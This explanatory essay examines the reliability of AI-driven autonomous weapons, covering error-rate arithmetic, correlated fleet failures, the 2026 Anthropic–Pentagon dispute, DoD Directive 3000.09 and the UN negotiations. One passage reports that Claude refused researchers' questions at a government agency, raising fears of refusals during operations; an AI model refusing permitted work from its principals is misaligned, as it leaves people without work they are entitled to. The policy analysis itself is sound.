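Whether the weapon makes fewer errors than soldiers would probably depend on how often it leaves its envelope. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack in 2% of cases, while the weapon does so in 1% of cases inside its envelope and 10% outside it. If u is the share of cases outside, the weapon's error rate is 1% × (1 − u) + 10% × u, which is below 2% when u is below about 11%. Arkin's claim could therefore hold for a weapon at sea but not for the same software in a town. An enemy who wanted the weapon to fail would try to raise u above 11%.

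### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Two forces with the same error rate can still carry very different risks. Suppose an army launches 1,000 identical weapons, and each has a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong target. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.001, or one, whether the weapons fail independently or all together. But the possible outcomes differ:

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
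|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of exactly one error | 37% | 0% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | Less than one in a million | One in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 errors at once | Practically zero | One in 1,000 |

If the army launched 1,000 such weapons every day, with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a shared failure each day, it would have about a 31% chance of at least one mass failure within a year and would see no failures on the other days.

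Scharre's main argument is that identical weapons have identical software flaws, whereas different people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes. He asks armies to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do before anyone stopped them. Even if an autonomous weapon failed less often than a soldier, a fault across a whole fleet could lead to what he calls "mass fratricide", attacks on friendly forces all along the front. In 2018 the digital rights group EFF argued that an attacker who can take control of one drone may be able to take control of every drone with the same code.

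Scharre also argues that accidents in complex, fast-moving systems are inevitable over a long enough period. But anything with a constant chance of failure, however small, will eventually fail, so an army can't use this claim to judge whether to expect a mass failure within a year or within a thousand years.

Real fleets fall between the two columns of the table. Identical drones see different objects from different angles, so a flaw that affects one won't always affect the rest. People's errors aren't fully independent. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software, and one false intelligence report can mislead a whole brigade. An army could reduce the risk by giving its weapons different models, but different models can share a weakness, as the attack on several superhuman Go programs showed.

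Launching the weapons ten at a time, and checking what each group hit before launching the next, could help much more. A shared flaw would then cause ten errors instead of 1,000, and the expected number of errors would fall from one to 0.01. If the weapons failed independently, the same checks would prevent hardly any errors, because one weapon's mistake would be no evidence that the next weapon would fail. Supervision can therefore prevent a disaster even when it is too slow to stop the first error. But this works only if someone can tell what the first ten weapons hit and the enemy leaves enough time to find out.

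### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the reliability of AI for autonomous weapons became part of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic. The Pentagon already used Anthropic's Claude models for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but the company's contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose.

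Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He said such weapons might prove critical for national defence and did not reject them in principle. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

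Amodei's company knows its models better than outsiders do, so his judgement deserves some weight. But his statement includes no error rates or test results, and he made it as a party to a contract dispute. His expert opinion is consistent with the four-premise argument but is not independent evidence for any of the premises.

NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to letting a company dictate how the military makes operational decisions. The Pentagon did not argue that Claude was reliable enough, so in public the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limits.

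On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued designations under two laws to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain. A federal judge in California ruled in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

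The appeals court also considered a different kind of reliability, which was whether the model would cooperate. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the reported refusals.

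A weapon can fail by not acting or by attacking the wrong target. In his statement, Amodei stressed the danger to soldiers and civilians from a weapon that performs badly, while the Pentagon worried about a model that stops working when soldiers need it. The court had to decide only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, so its ruling doesn't establish how likely Claude is to refuse.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to decline (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing. The same week, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)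 quotes his complaint that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement.

### Large general models and small vision models

Amodei's remark was about frontier systems, large general models that can respond to almost any request in words. Drones in Ukraine use much smaller vision models that run onboard and detect a limited set of objects. Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons in use there vital to the defence of democracy.

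The two kinds of model would probably fail in different ways. A frontier model usually runs in a data centre, so a drone that depended on one would need a radio link, which the enemy could jam. Militaries are more likely to use such a model in a headquarters, where it could select targets for many weapons at once. A single misinterpretation could then misdirect all of them, even if each weapon carried different software.

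Small vision models are easier to test than general ones. Their makers can list the classes of object that a model recognises and measure its errors for each, in summer and in snow. A general model may cope better with unfamiliar objects, as CLIP did with sketches, but its answers also depend on the wording of its instructions and the rest of the conversation, so testers have far more combinations to try. To find out how often a drone's vision model mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, an army has to test that model and can't rely on experience with Claude.

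## What rules demand of a weapon's reliability

Directive 3000.09 has been the United States' written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. The directive sets out what the Pentagon must test and who must approve the result, but it bans no particular weapon.

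### Testing against an adaptive enemy

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. The directive counts errors caused by jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as failures, so a maker can't blame the enemy when its weapon attacks a decoy.

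Better evidence that a weapon meets this rule would come from an independent team that tried to make it err and recorded how many attempts each error took. The team would have copies of the weapon, months to practise and the materials a real enemy would have. A high score on held-out images would not satisfy the rule. The words "realistic and practicable" limit what the team may do, much as the set S limits the opponent in adversarial training. A learned system could pass such a test, but the result would cover only the tricks this team thought of.

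The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains none itself. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing missions. Including missions is reasonable, since a weapon could avoid every unintended engagement by never firing. But nobody can tell whether a weapon meets the standard until someone sets the acceptable level, and that choice also determines how much testing is needed. By the rule of three, demonstrating a limit of one wrong attack in 10,000 engagements takes 100 times as many trials as demonstrating a limit of one in 100.

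### Retesting and senior review

After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change to it requires new tests to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing. As written, these rules cover drift as well as new software.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which is hard to combine with thorough retesting. If the limit is one wrong attack in 1,000, each version needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, so a model updated weekly needs 156,000 a year. Only simulation and recorded data could supply that many, and the directive encourages automated tools. Passing tests on a library of difficult recorded cases that the makers never see would be good evidence that an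 update has not brought back old mistakes. Testers could then focus live trials on what had changed at the front.

All this depends on someone monitoring the weapon after it is deployed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey can't show how many weapons will go unmonitored.

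Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. An approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" change substantially. This list suits learned systems because it includes most of the ways the cases they handle can stop resembling their training data.

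Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, though not from the testing rules. Terminal guidance is exempt because a person has selected the target. A drone sent to find any tank of a given model still needs the review, because the directive does not count a type of target as a selected target. Weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against incoming objects are also exempt if an operator supervises them. Patriot's automatic mode would probably have qualified for this exemption.

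The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon.

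### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported later in September that the new text was still unpublished. None seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest available to the public.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Its definition of robustness is more demanding because it includes maintaining "a level of performance" "outside intended operating conditions". Testers can try a weapon in some conditions it was not built for, but they can't try them all. A narrower requirement, that the weapon detect when it is outside its intended conditions and hold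 its fire, would be easier to check because testers could measure how often it did so. However, detectors of unfamiliar images still miss many of them.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. His letter, published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision compressed testing or sped up fielding. He was worried about friendly fire and harm to civilians, and pointed out that the United States could lose its bases on an ally's territory after an accident there, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one. The enemy would not need to raise the weapon's error rate much, because one serious failure might be enough.

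The memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing and evaluation and for standard test methods within 120 days, and nothing in it orders less testing. But it also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a later memo on anti-drone weapons, dated 28 September, suggests what that can mean. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the later memo allows interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk, and forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The limit on repeat reviews saves wasted effort with an ordinary gun, but if the weapon uses a learned model, officials would have to count a new type of enemy or civilian drone as a material change, even if the software were unchanged.

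### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the US military approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

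The passages that Bloomberg quoted set no standard for how well the AI or the person monitoring it must perform. Human monitoring also failed with Patriot. The Pentagon could test such monitoring by inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many the supervisors stop in time. The exercises would have to be long and mostly uneventful, because a supervisor who expects an error every few minutes will be unusually alert.

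### The Senate bill and the testing office

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review process into statute and require weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Congress had not settled the final bill by early December.

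Two of the proposals would produce evidence that hardly exists today. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. A neural network can't supply its logic in a form a person could follow, but it can store the image, the score for each label and the weapon's position. Investigators could then compare those records with what the weapon hit. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters, so patterns appear sooner.

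The bill assigns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent testing office, to check performance against adaptive adversaries. Hegseth ordered the office to cut about half its staff in May 2025, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Fewer testers can still run a good test, but weapons that use machine learning need more tests than older ones, since each new model and each change at the front may require another.

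National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the same bill would create a command for robots and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests. Its staff would know the weapons well and have to fight with them, which is a reason to test honestly, but they would also be under pressure to field the weapons quickly. Hegseth is already preparing a similar command, which officials want operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

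### The words removed from the UN draft

International rules are less developed. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2026, a group of experts from its member states finished three years of work on elements of a possible agreement about autonomous weapons. A draft circulated in July would prohibit the use of these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as required by international humanitarian law, the law that governs fighting in war. It would also require the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argued in a working paper that these two provisions put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

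Predictability and reliability are different. Suppose an artillery shell lands within 200 metres of its aim point 95% of the time. It often misses, but a commander can check that circle for civilians before firing. A drone that picks the right kind of target 99% of the time is more reliable, but if it searches 50 square kilometres, a rare mistake could happen anywhere in an area about 400 times as large. The law requires the commander to judge each attack, so a low average error rate is not enough.

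The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) states that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

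According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia were behind the deletions and also secured the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The Post relied on unnamed sources for its account of the closed session. In Segye Ilbo's summary, those sources described about 15 hours of rapid edits by roughly ten legal experts from each country, which smaller delegations struggled to follow. Neither government answered the Post's questions. The Post also noted that the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's directive.

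### For and against binding rules

The United States and Russia argue existing law is enough. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. India and Turkey also support the American position, according to Le Poidevin of Reuters. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, Turkey's delegate says the text's references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

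This position has some merit. Indiscriminate attacks are illegal with any weapon, and a separate duty to make weapons explainable might exclude a neural network that hits fewer civilians than the alternatives. But this is a better argument against requiring weapons to be explainable than against requiring them to be reliable. The position also leaves each government to decide, usually in secret, how much evidence its own weapons need. A country that already demands reliability in its own directive would give up little by accepting the same requirement in a treaty, unless it objects to other countries judging whether it has complied.

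The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. In August it also proposed restricting the remaining weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A grain lorry becomes a military objective only through its use, so the restriction would keep learned systems away from many cases of concept shift. It would not prevent every case, since a tank's crew may have surrendered.

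Limits on a weapon's use can also make it more predictable without a better model. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists limits that the draft included on the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements. If a drone carries one warhead and shuts down after ten minutes or on leaving a chosen square kilometre, it can make only one attack, inside that square, however bad its classifier is. The commander can check beforehand what is there. Engineers can test the timer and the boundary, including under jamming, much as they test any other equipment. This is the easiest kind of proof to provide for a learned system, but such limits suit a short attack on a known position far better than a search lasting hours, during which civilians may move in.

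Treaty supporters had hoped to start formal negotiations in November. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, supported this, but the parties decide by consensus. On 21 November they instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. The group could restore the deleted words, but the word "reliable" would have little effect unless the instrument also specified what error rate is acceptable, in which conditions, and who checks the tests.
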